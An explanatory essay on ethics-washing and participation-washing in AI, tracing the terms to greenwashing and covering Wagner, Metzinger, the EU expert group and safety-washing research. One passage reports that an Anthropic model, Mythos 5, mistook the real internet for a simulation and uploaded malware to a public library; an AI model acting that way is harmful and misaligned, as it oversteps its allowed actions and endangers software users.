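# Ethics-washing and participation-washing: where the charges came from and what they mean

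## What are critics accusing AI companies of?

Critics accuse an organisation of ethics-washing when they believe its displays of commitment to ethics, such as written principles, an advisory board or a staff of ethicists, do not constrain what it does. They accuse it of participation-washing when they believe it presents people's involvement as inclusion or shared power, although those people had little influence or got too little in return for their work. Both terms follow the pattern of "greenwashing", the older term for making an organisation look more environmentally responsible than it is. Politicians, universities and development agencies have faced similar complaints. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies face them mainly over their published principles, ethics boards and public consultations.

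### Principles, boards and consultations

AI principles are public documents that commit a company to values such as fairness, transparency and safety. Governments and international bodies publish them too. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) reports that the most cited frameworks converge on doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and transparency. Some principles concern who should make decisions about AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has called for democratic processes to settle the key ones, as Daly noted in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026). Scholars often complain that such documents are abstract and have no means of enforcement.

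An ethics board or office is a group of employees or invited outsiders who review a company's projects for ethical problems. It may be called a responsible-AI team, governance committee or review panel, and its power can range from stopping a product launch to only writing a memo about it. Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* and argues that an ethics team with no power to challenge development decisions may end up as a mere adviser, with little effect on what the company releases.

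Consultations on model behaviour are newer. Several developers now write down how their AI models should behave. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution, and the current version, published in January 2026, runs to 84 pages, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" that September, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Anthropic has a model write sample answers that fit the constitution and rank possible answers, then uses that material to train later versions.

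Because these documents affect what many users see, companies have begun to ask outsiders about them. Anthropic sought comments from experts, including law teachers, a California judge and a Vatican official. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries each read a set of prompts and ranked four candidate answers to each one. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and sent the proposals to internal review. OpenAI, which kept the final decision, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Whether this deserves to be called participation-washing depends largely on how the company described it.

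### What the words cover

Definitions of ethics-washing agree that it involves a mismatch between words and conduct, but they differ on whether it must be intentional. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, defines it as "feigning ethical consideration" for the sake of reputation, which implies intent. *Digital ethicswashing*, a systematic literature review by Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), describes misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI while no substantive ethical theory, argument or application is in place and no ethicists are involved. Read strictly, that definition would exclude a company that hired good ethicists and ignored them, which is the case many critics most want to catch. Wilfley and colleagues leave motive out and apply the term to cases in which ethics has become a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. Their definition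 is easier to apply because a critic can compare an ethics board's advice with the company's decisions without knowing the executives' motives.

Participation-washing has a wider range of meanings. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, use the term for efforts that are wrongly labelled participation, that organisers carry out weakly, or that use participants' voices to support aims the organisers had already fixed. *The Right to AI* (2025) equates it with tokenism, or asking people for their views while giving them no power over decisions. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, add the complaint that web users, photographers and paid labellers do the work of supplying the material AI systems learn from, often without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

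A critic who alleges participation-washing may be objecting that people had no say or that they got nothing for their work, and an organisation can be guilty of either without the other. The term also overlaps with ethics-washing. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* uses "participation washing" for ethical principles that have little bearing on actual decisions, which most writers would call ethics-washing. The simplest way to distinguish the two is by what the organisation puts on display, which is values in ethics-washing and the involvement of other people in participation-washing.

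### The parts of a washing charge

Every charge of ethics-washing or participation-washing has four parts: a display, a gap between the display and practice, an audience, and a benefit to the organisation. Suppose a company announces an external ethics board (the display), but the board never sees a product before its release (the gap). Legislators drafting an AI law (the audience) hear about the board, decide that the industry is regulating itself, and shelve the draft (the benefit). Without the announcement, the company would merely be neglecting ethics, and if the board did see the products and could change them, the announcement would be ordinary publicity.

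The display is the easiest part to document. Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, contained any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of those used the word "ethics" in the body. These counts show a mismatch between the label and the text beneath it, and they suggest which concerns OpenAI prefers to talk about. They cannot establish a gap between display and conduct, because a company could stop using the word "ethics" and still behave well.

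The gap is harder to show, and it can open without anyone intending it. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression", where ethical oversight exists on paper but loses influence as competition increases. Shorter development cycles leave less time for review. Responsibility is split among engineers, lawyers, policy staff and product managers until nobody clearly holds it. Senior people keep defending the principles in public while decisions follow the release schedule. Frimpong relied on corporate documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes. These sources make the account plausible but don't show how often this happens inside the four companies.

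Frimpong distinguishes ethics suppression from ethics-washing because ethics-washing concerns outward signalling, while suppression concerns what happens inside the organisation. In practice the two will often overlap. A company that keeps advertising a review board after the board has lost its power is signalling oversight it no longer has, whatever caused the loss.

A critic who cites a document such as Anthropic's constitution also has to specify whether the model failed to follow it or the company failed to act on its published values. The Harvard Gazette reports that in summer 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 model mistook the real internet for a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library. That arguably breached one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. But it was a failure of training, which Anthropic disclosed, and the company had warned when it published the constitution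 that Claude's behaviour might not always match the text. A charge of ethics-washing would need more, such as evidence that Anthropic had claimed the model was more reliable than the company knew it to be.

The audience for ethics-washing or participation-washing may be regulators, customers, investors, journalists, the company's own staff, or the participants themselves, who may believe they are shaping a product when they are not. The benefit to the company depends on the audience. Frimpong cites the argument that voluntary ethics frameworks relieve outside pressure on companies and help them avoid stricter rules. Customers bring sales and trust, and participants bring ideas and data. A benefit alone is poor evidence of motive, because a company with an effective ethics board also improves its reputation.

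### Where "-washing" comes from

The suffix "-wash" comes from whitewash, a white coating for walls. Merriam-Webster's *Whitewash* dates the noun to about 1584 and the verb to 1591. The figurative sense of covering up faults came later, in the 1760s according to Dictionary.com's entry for *whitewashing*. For a long time, other "-wash" words named colours of paint, such as "yellowwash", for which Wiktionary's *-wash* gives an example from 1848. The modern pattern dates from the 1980s. The earliest example of "greenwash" in this sense that Grammarphobia's *Greenwashing and pinkwashing* (2022) found is from August 1983, when a Colorado newspaper editorial mocked a plan for open land between two towns as a "political greenwash". Many writers credit the environmentalist Jay Westerveld with coining "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay about hotel towels, but Grammarphobia searched for the essay and could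 not find it. Pinkwashing, sportswashing and many others followed, and the suffix itself came to suggest insincerity.

### AI-washing and safety-washing

AI-washing sounds similar but means that a company exaggerates how much AI its product contains, usually to attract customers or investors. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) describes it as symbolic adoption in place of real innovation. Regulators can often check such claims, since a product either runs on AI or does not, but they cannot check in the same way whether a company takes fairness seriously. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two companies for misleading statements about their use of AI. In 2026 journalists also used the word for employers who blamed layoffs on AI when the real reason may have been cost-cutting.

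In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) extend the term to companies that hide their use of AI, and test how people react to false claims and false denials of AI use. They gave 401 Americans a story about an invented health insurer that either claimed to use AI or denied it, and then revealed whether it did. Participants judged an insurer that secretly used AI more harshly than one that truthfully said it used none. Falsely claiming to use AI did the insurer no measurable harm compared with truthfully claiming it. The experiment did not test false claims about ethics, so it does not show how people react to those.

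Safety-washing is closer to ethics-washing. In the narrow sense, it means passing off ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, modeled on "greenwashing", in *Safetywashing*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. One reader replied that AI ethics researchers had already been using it in 2018.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how much room there is to present gains in capability as progress on safety. The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the one dimension along which the models differ most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then measured how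 closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of how well a model answers in the way people prefer, while the ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A high correlation does not show that any company has done this. The researchers also point out that a safety test with a low correlation is not necessarily a good one.

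Some writers use "safety-washing" more broadly. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), misrepresenting capability work is only one form of it. Once the term also covers companies that exaggerate their general commitment to safety, it is hard to distinguish from ethics-washing, except that the claims are about safety instead of ethics.

### Three different accusations

Critics use "ethics-washing" and "participation-washing" for accusations of very different strength. The cynicism charge is that the organisation knows the exercise is empty and runs it to mislead people or avoid regulation. The overstatement charge is that the organisation presents the exercise as more influential or democratic than it was, even if everyone involved was sincere. The extraction charge is that the organisation takes participants' labour, data or knowledge for its own benefit without consent, credit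 or pay.

The difference matters because each accusation needs different evidence. To show cynicism, a critic has to show what managers knew, which usually takes internal messages or testimony from people who were present. A critic can show overstatement without that access by comparing the company's announcement with the record of what the exercise changed, if the company has published one. To show extraction, a critic needs to establish what participants agreed to, whether they could refuse, and what they received.

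The remedies differ as well. A company that has overstated a consultation can correct its description or give participants the influence it advertised. Neither step is much use if the company is acting in bad faith, so there is a stronger case for outside rules that do not depend on its goodwill. For unpaid and unacknowledged work, Sloane and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent, let people opt out and offer compensation. But paying participants would not answer a complaint about influence, because a company could pay them generously and still claim, wrongly, that they had decided something.

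## What did the AI critics take from greenwashing?

The standard example of greenwashing is a hotel that asked its guests to reuse their towels. In the usual account, the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld, then a student, stopped at a resort in Fiji during a research trip to Samoa. A card in his room, headed "Save Our Planet", asked guests to hang up any towels they would reuse. According to *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends* (Gatti, Conti and Seele, 2025), the hotel was expanding at the time with little regard for the land around it. Westerveld wrote about the contrast in a 1986 essay, "It all comes out in the greenwash". The request would also have saved the hotel money, as the American environmental group NRDC notes in its guide *What Is Greenwashing?*. Grammarphobia could not find the essay, so the story rests on later retellings, including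 an interview Westerveld gave in 2011.

Nothing on the card was false, because reusing towels does save water. Westerveld objected to what the hotel left out, and later writers have understood the omission in two ways. Some object to the hidden motive. Mcmurray (2015), in *Hotel 'greenwashing' dirties eco-friendly reputation*, defines greenwashing as promoting environmentally friendly programmes while "hiding ulterior motives". This definition seems too broad. A hotel saves just as much water whether or not it also cuts its laundry bill, and almost any profitable environmental measure would count as greenwashing unless the company advertised the profit.

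The better complaint is that the hotel didn't mention the rest of its business. Guests who read the card would probably form an opinion of the whole hotel, and knowing about the construction work might have changed it. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) takes a firm's overall record into account, defining greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. Under this definition, the firm's motive doesn't matter, and the same card would not count as greenwashing in a hotel with a good environmental record.

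Critics of AI companies rely on the same idea. The announcement of an ethics board may be accurate in every detail and still mislead people into believing that the board can stop a dangerous product.

### Bluewashing

In July 2000 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, posed for a photograph shaking hands with Philip Knight, the head of Nike, which was joining the UN Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour and the environment. Joining was voluntary, and the compact had no means of enforcement. Critics said companies were using it to benefit from the UN's good name, and they called this bluewashing, after the colour of the UN flag.

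Gatti and colleagues cite reports that Nike was then producing clothes in countries whose governments suppressed independent unions, and where workers faced threats if they tried to organise. They also cite research by Berliner and Prakash, who compared members of the compact with companies that had not joined. Members did worse on the things that are expensive to change, while making cheap and rather superficial improvements elsewhere. This comparison is better evidence than one photograph, but it doesn't show whether membership caused the difference. Companies with poor records may have had the most reason to join.

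Bluewashing differs from the towel case because the credibility comes from an outside body. AI companies can gain credibility the same way by appointing a respected professor or joining a partnership with charities and universities. The outsiders may be entirely sincere, which is part of what makes the association valuable. In 2019 the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the term "bluewashing" in digital ethics to companies that make themselves look more ethical than they are. He observed that a company may find it cheaper to persuade people that its AI is ethical than to make it so.

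### The forms greenwashing takes

Outright lies are only a small part of what researchers and regulators have called greenwashing. In one case, in 1993, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, challenged PerfectData for selling an "ozone friendly" aerosol cleaner that contained ozone-depleting chemicals. Delmas and Burbano describe a case of false labeling, in which ten LG refrigerator models carried the government-backed Energy Star label but used too much electricity to qualify for it.

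More often the claim is vague or selective. In 2021 Adidas advertised a shoe as "50% recycled", and France's advertising watchdog objected that the company had not backed up the claim and that buyers could not tell what it referred to. In 2009 the FTC charged the retailer Kmart over disposable plates sold as biodegradable. Most customers put the plates in the rubbish, which went to landfills and incinerators, where they would not break down as they may well have done in a compost heap. As with the towels, the claim was true under conditions the seller did not mention.

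Companies can also advertise their green projects while lobbying against environmental law. General Electric ran a campaign called "Ecomagination" about its environmental work, and Delmas and Burbano report that it was fighting new federal clean-air requirements at the same time.

In 2007 TerraChoice, a marketing consultancy, published its "sins of greenwashing", one of two checklists that shaped how people look for these practices. The sins include vagueness, missing proof, irrelevance, false labels and fibbing. TerraChoice found at least one in over 95% of the products in its 2008–2009 survey. That figure counts missing proof together with lies, and a test that nearly every product fails doesn't help much in finding the dishonest ones. Gatti and colleagues also note that TerraChoice had a commercial interest in the subject.

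Greenpeace's criteria, from around 2005, are about companies instead of products, and they transfer to AI more easily. Greenpeace looked for companies that:

- promoted a green project while their core business was polluting;
- spent more on advertising an environmental achievement than on the achievement itself;
- talked about their green commitments while lobbying against environmental laws;
- presented something the law already required as a voluntary good deed.

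The last three apply to AI ethics with almost no rewording. A critic can compare a company's published principles with its lobbying record, or ask whether a new "commitment" was already a legal duty. The criterion about core business is harder to use. Few dispute that burning oil pollutes, but people disagree about whether building advanced AI is harmful in itself, so a critic who assumes it is will persuade only those who already agree.

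### Why companies do it

Delmas and Burbano put weak and uncertain regulation first among the causes of greenwashing. When they wrote, US federal law covered greenwashing only in the advertising of products and services, and the FTC seldom acted on it. The FTC brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. A company could not easily predict which claims would get it into trouble, and could reasonably expect that none would. Campaigners and journalists filled part of the gap, but they could damage only a company's reputation.

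Other pressures come from the market. Customers and investors reward companies that look green, and companies copy their rivals. Once most companies in an industry have made a statement, a company that hasn't starts to look as if it is admitting fault. The bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it had fallen behind its competitors in making public commitments.

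Greenwashing can also happen by accident. A marketing department may overstate a product's virtues because nobody in product development has corrected it. A new chief executive may announce a change that a large, old company then takes years to carry out. Managers are often too optimistic, or they promise something today and put off doing it. Frimpong's term "ethics suppression" describes a similar problem at AI companies, where a review process loses its power as competition grows.

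The list of causes is best read as a guide to where an investigator should look. Delmas and Burbano assembled their account from earlier work in management and psychology, and they did not compare how much companies greenwash under strict and lax rules. The FTC's figures show that enforcement was rare, which is a plausible explanation for the greenwashing but not one the figures can confirm.

### Machinewashing

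The word "machinewashing" reached a general audience in January 2019, when Nick Obradovich and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab used it in the Boston Globe. They argued that technology companies were trying to calm public fears about lost jobs, biased algorithms and fatal crashes of self-driving cars, and that some of their publicity campaigns gave an impression of change that nobody could verify. Peter Seele and Mario Schultz credit the word to Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy who had written about ethics-washing in 2018.

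Seele and Schultz's *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022) is the most systematic attempt to apply greenwashing research to AI. They compare the two practices in five steps: causes, companies' aims, companies' actions, examples, and consequences.

Seele and Schultz start from Delmas and Burbano's list of the causes of greenwashing and find the same conditions around AI. Rules are unsettled, competitors are publishing principles, and customers, investors and activists are asking questions. The goals are similar too. Companies want a good reputation, an advantage over rivals and public acceptance of their business. Seele and Schultz add that large technology companies want to keep control of their data and of the debate about AI ethics.

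They sort the practices into five types and give examples of each:

| Type | Example from greenwashing | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading words | Calling a product "eco-friendly" without saying what that means | IBM's claim that its Watson system was helping doctors "outthink cancer" |
| Misleading images and labels | An eco-label on a product that does not meet the standard | Sophia, a humanlike show robot that critics said misrepresented what AI could do |
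| Omission | Leaving out that the law required an improvement | Using intellectual property rights to keep outsiders from examining an algorithm |
| Symbolic action | Making efficient light bulbs in a factory that pollutes rivers | An ethics board or in-house philosopher whose work has no effect |
| Lobbying | Opposing environmental laws behind a green image | Funding university research on AI ethics in order to influence regulation |

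A company may gain customers, investors and loyal staff from the practice, or suffer a backlash if someone exposes it. Seele and Schultz share the worry, cited by Frimpong, that ethics programmes help companies avoid stricter rules.

They use this comparison to define machinewashing as "a strategy that organizations adopt to engage in misleading behavior" about ethical AI. An organization may mislead through words, images, omissions, or the algorithm itself, for instance by passing off a program as a human. They add that machinewashing goes beyond greenwashing because it can include lobbying and other efforts to prevent stricter regulation.

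That last distinction is hard to maintain, because greenwashing also includes lobbying behind a green image. Greenpeace was already listing companies that did this, General Electric is a textbook case, and Seele and Schultz's own list of greenwashing practices includes covert lobbying. AI companies may do more of it.

The definition is also broader than "ethics-washing" because it includes IBM's claim about cancer and the publicity around Sophia, which are cases of AI-washing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, in turn, counts an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as a type of AI-washing. Critics can make a more precise accusation by using the narrower words.

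A more serious problem is that Seele and Schultz define machinewashing as a deliberate "strategy", an assumption they carry over from much of the greenwashing literature. Yet Delmas and Burbano, whose list of causes they use, describe companies that mislead people through muddle, delay and wishful thinking. Seele and Schultz's definition excludes those companies, even though they mislead the public just as badly. A definition that leaves out intention, like Delmas and Burbano's, would include them.

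It is also unclear how far washing depends on somebody noticing it. In a book co-written with Seele, Gatti and colleagues describe greenwashing as the product of both a misleading message and an accusation, and say that it depends partly on the observer. Seele and Schultz say much the same about machinewashing, and suggest that researchers develop a scale to measure how far people perceive it. Such a scale would be useful for studying trust, but it would measure suspicion, and people can suspect an honest company or trust a dishonest one. An ethics board's power to change a decision does not depend on what the public thinks of the board.

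Seele and Schultz offer their comparison as a starting point for research and say that most of the work on the subject is conceptual. The comparison shows where to look for misleading conduct, but not how common such conduct is among AI companies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Environmental critics can measure pollution. Investigators could prove that Volkswagen had installed software in 11 million cars to cheat emissions tests because nitrogen oxide emissions can be measured in grams and compared with a legal limit. There is no agreed unit for an ethics board's influence. Counting the recommendations a company accepted would give a high score to a board that won ninety changes of wording but lost the only argument about a product launch. The count would also miss some influence, such as when engineers abandon an idea because they expect the board to object.

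The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because people also dispute environmental claims about things that can be measured. Kmart and the FTC could agree on what the plates were made of and still disagree about whether to call them "biodegradable". Carbon offsets, which companies buy to cancel out their own emissions, are counted in tonnes, but people argue bitterly about the counts. The Small Planet Institute cites a Guardian investigation which concluded that over 90% of the rainforest credits approved by Verra, a leading certifier, might be worthless, though Verra denied it.

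Measurement also works much better for products, such as a refrigerator that an inspector can test, than for whole companies. Delmas and Burbano thought it was so difficult to judge how green an entire firm is, and how far it misrepresents this, that regulation would be daunting. Charges of ethics-washing are nearly always about the company, so they resemble the kind of greenwashing that researchers and regulators have found hardest to measure.

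Seele and Schultz list other differences. AI systems are opaque even to experts, companies can change them overnight with a software update, and their harms are less visible than an oil spill. When they wrote, there were also few watchdog groups like those that follow polluters. They conclude that an outsider can hardly assess machinewashing unless the company shares its code or accepts an audit. This is a good point about claims that a particular system is fair or safe, although researchers can learn a fair amount by running test cases on a system. It matters less for a charge against an ethics board, because a critic who wants to find out whether the board can stop a launch needs minutes and emails rather than source code.

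The other large difference is legal. In the United States, the FTC can act against environmental claims under its general power to stop deceptive practices. It first published guidelines on such claims in 1992, according to O'Reilly's *The Business Book*. A 2012 revision of these "Green Guides" covers terms such as "recyclable" and "biodegradable". The guides do not bind companies directly, and the FTC still has to show that a claim was deceptive.

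The European Union has gone further with Directive 2024/825, on consumer protection for the green transition, which requires member states to apply its rules from 27 September 2026. It prohibits generic claims such as "eco-friendly" from companies that cannot demonstrate excellent environmental performance. It also prohibits claims that a product is climate-neutral because of offsets, and sustainability labels not backed by a certification scheme or a public authority. Two of its other rules look much like the campaigners' old complaints. A company may not present a legal requirement as a special feature of its product, and it may not make an environmental claim about its whole business when the claim is true of only one activity. The second rule covers company-level claims, which US law did not cover when Delmas and Burbano wrote, and is close to Westerveld's objection to the hotel.

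No comparable list exists for claims about AI ethics, but general consumer law applies to them. A company that told customers an independent board had approved a product, when no board had seen it, could be breaking the law in both Europe and the United States. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also covers companies that break a code of conduct after telling customers they are bound by it. But the commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and most published AI principles are only aspirations. Promising an ethics board a veto over every launch would therefore carry a legal risk that promising to develop AI responsibly does not.

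## Who first spoke of ethics-washing, and why did ethics boards become the main example?

Writers usually cite Ben Wagner's five-page chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) as the source of "ethics-washing". Wagner, who was then running a computing lab at Vienna University of Economics and Business, put the word in quotation marks in his subtitle. In his first footnote, he credited it to Chris Marsden, a British law professor who had spoken at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, and gave the minute and second of the recording.

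Marsden doesn't seem to have claimed it either. In *Interoperability*, a 2019 SCL article on regulating AI, he and Rob Nicholls accused technology companies and their advisers of "ethics washing". They cited other scholars for the point and did not mention the Cambridge talk.

Other writers cite the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who is the main source on ethics-washing in Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). His newspaper article on the subject probably reached more people than Wagner's chapter, but it appeared in April 2019, almost a year after Marsden's talk.

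Critics made this complaint before the term "ethics-washing" existed. In November 2017, when the British government was planning a centre for data ethics, the technology site The Register asked whether it would be "another toothless wonder". That December, Marsden copied part of the article onto his blog, *Regulating Code*, including a warning that the centre would be a wasted effort if nobody listened to it. In *Making sense of data ethics*, Hasselbalch (2019) cites a complaint in a Danish editorial from March 2018 that such initiatives drew attention away from public bodies' mishandling of citizens' data.

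Sociologists of medicine had made a similar charge even earlier. *Public trust and 'ethics review' as a commodity* (2017), a study of the company behind Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, cites several who argued that biomedical organisations displayed their ethics mainly to win public confidence. By the mid-2010s, business scholars were also writing about "CSR-washing", meaning insincere claims of corporate social responsibility.

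Marsden was using the word "ethics-washing" in public by May 2018. Wagner put it into print that year, and later scholars, including Hasselbalch, picked it up from him. Someone else may have used it earlier, since anyone who knew "greenwashing" could have made it up. Attributions in this field are imprecise. For example, Seele and Schultz trace "machinewashing" to Wagner, but the word does not appear in his chapter.

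The origin of "ethics-shopping" is clearer. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, used the term in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* of 9 March 2018. The group feared that a patchwork of rules would lead companies to move AI work to regions with lower ethical standards, and it asked for a common international framework. Later writers widened the meaning. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* uses the term for companies choosing whichever principles limit them least, which they can do without relocating any work.

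### Ethics in place of law

Wagner objected to the use of ethics as a substitute for regulation. He wrote that policymakers agreed something had to be done about technology but could not say what, and that ethics gave them an easy answer. Governments that were "unable or unwilling" to regulate could point to a company's ethical framework instead. He called ethics the new "industry self-regulation", and thought this use of it was unfair to the many people who had worked seriously on the ethics of technology.

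Wagner's example from industry was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, but took no responsibility for the data and blamed the British government. DataEthics.eu's *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018.

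This is one listener's account of one speaker, so it can't show that DeepMind had a strategy. It does show what worried Wagner, which was that the speaker answered a legal complaint against the company by talking about its ethics.

Wagner's better example was the European Commission, which had announced that it would draft ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter. Fundamental rights are binding, but a right restated in a voluntary guideline becomes what he called a "potential" right, and nobody can go to court over it.

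The Commission had also hinted that it might legislate later, but did not say what would prompt it to. Wagner drew the odd conclusion that if only frequent and well-publicised violations would bring about a law, a company that wanted these rights to become binding might have to keep violating them.

He praised the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which creates enforceable rights, and argued that the EU was treating AI less strictly than it had treated personal data.

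To separate serious or "thick" approaches from "thin" ones, Wagner proposed six minimum criteria:

1. Organisers engage early and regularly with everyone who has a stake in the technology.
2. There is a mechanism for independent outside oversight, though it need not be public.
3. Decision-making is transparent, so that people can see why the organisation decided as it did.
4. The standards are stable, and the organisation can justify choosing some values and rights over others.
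5. Ethics does not take the place of fundamental rights or human rights.
6. The organisation states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner said both DeepMind and the Commission had failed to meet many of these criteria, but he did not go through them one by one. The Commission could fairly have argued that it met the first, because it had promised a large consultation.

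Wagner's first criterion was outside participation. A leading critic of ethics-washing was therefore recommending participation as part of the remedy in 2018, and within two years Sloane and colleagues were warning of participation-washing. Wagner asked for "engagement" without saying how much influence it should bring, so a company could meet the criterion with well-attended meetings that changed nothing. None of his criteria explicitly requires that an outsider be able to stop a project, a power that later became the main test for ethics offices.

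### Metzinger and the EU expert group

The Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write its guidelines. One member was Metzinger, a professor at the University of Mainz. In slides he presented at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines came out, he defined ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019).

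This definition is narrower than most because it includes a purpose. It is also more unsettling, because even a serious debate can serve that purpose. A thorough discussion among good philosophers would give a company more time than a poor discussion would.

In his slides, Metzinger counted 23 company representatives in the group, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Only four members were philosophers. In *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta also counted lobbying associations as industry, which brought its total to 26, half the group. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, told them that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

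The main dispute was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

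According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers to "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh and document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as the person who got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

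Anyone can check the wording of the final document, but the explanation for it comes from two members who lost the argument. The split was also not simply between industry and everyone else. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped to draw the red lines. When Metzinger and others wrote a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that develop consciousness or escape human control, two academic ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group removed it. The group cut the section down to a footnote.

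The Commission published the guidelines on 8 April 2019, and Metzinger attacked them in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of. In longer extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted, he described them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and he saw the whole discussion as decoration for an investment strategy.

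Yet he also wrote that the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, and that the United States and China had nothing comparable. In his slides, he had already called them an excellent first step.

Metzinger's two judgements are compatible. The first is about how industry was using the debate, and the second compares the guidelines with other texts, most of which were worse. Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of the process, also found the guidelines unusually concrete. Citing Metzinger only as the insider who exposed the guidelines as a sham leaves out that he preferred them to everything else available.

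Other people close to the process disagreed about the guidelines. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he is not an independent witness because the two had worked together on passages that were dropped. Renda (2019), who was also one of the 52, took the opposite view in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*. He called the document extremely ambitious because companies would test its principles in a large pilot instead of just reading them.

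Metzinger's definition implies that the debate delayed regulation, and in one small way it did. The same expert group was supposed to advise the Commission on legislation, but Klöver and Fanta report that it suspended this work in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

The longer record is harder to interpret. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, which sets out options for discussion. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, ran under the question of whether the ethicists had been only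 a fig leaf.

The EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so the ethics debate did not prevent regulation in Europe. The Act prohibits social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by the police, which is close to two of the red lines the group had rejected. The debate may have delayed regulation, but nobody knows how quickly the EU would have acted without the guidelines, and some of the people who worked on them believed they were helping to prepare for a law.

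### Industry money in the universities

Metzinger also criticized industry funding of AI ethics research that spring. Facebook had given the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for a new AI ethics institute. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports his view that nobody believed Facebook was sincere and that the university had badly damaged its reputation. He wanted universities to take control of the debate from industry, and proposed that the EU spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics.

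Christoph Lütge, who headed the institute, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook. He added that even if people doubt a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". This is a reasonable answer to an accusation of insincerity, and it sets a standard that an institute can fail. But corporate money is most likely to influence which questions researchers choose to ask, and judging an institute by its outcomes doesn't reveal the questions it never asked.

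A more detailed account of that influence came from the United States in December 2019, when The Intercept published Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*. Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" had served a lobbying effort by Silicon Valley. He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. He left in August 2019, when Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

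He distinguished three possibilities for a controversial technology: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, and restrictions or bans. Companies can accept either of the first two. Research on making facial recognition "fair" suits them, he argued, because it implies that the technology needs adjusting and that a ban is unnecessary. In 2019 several American cities, including San Francisco, banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

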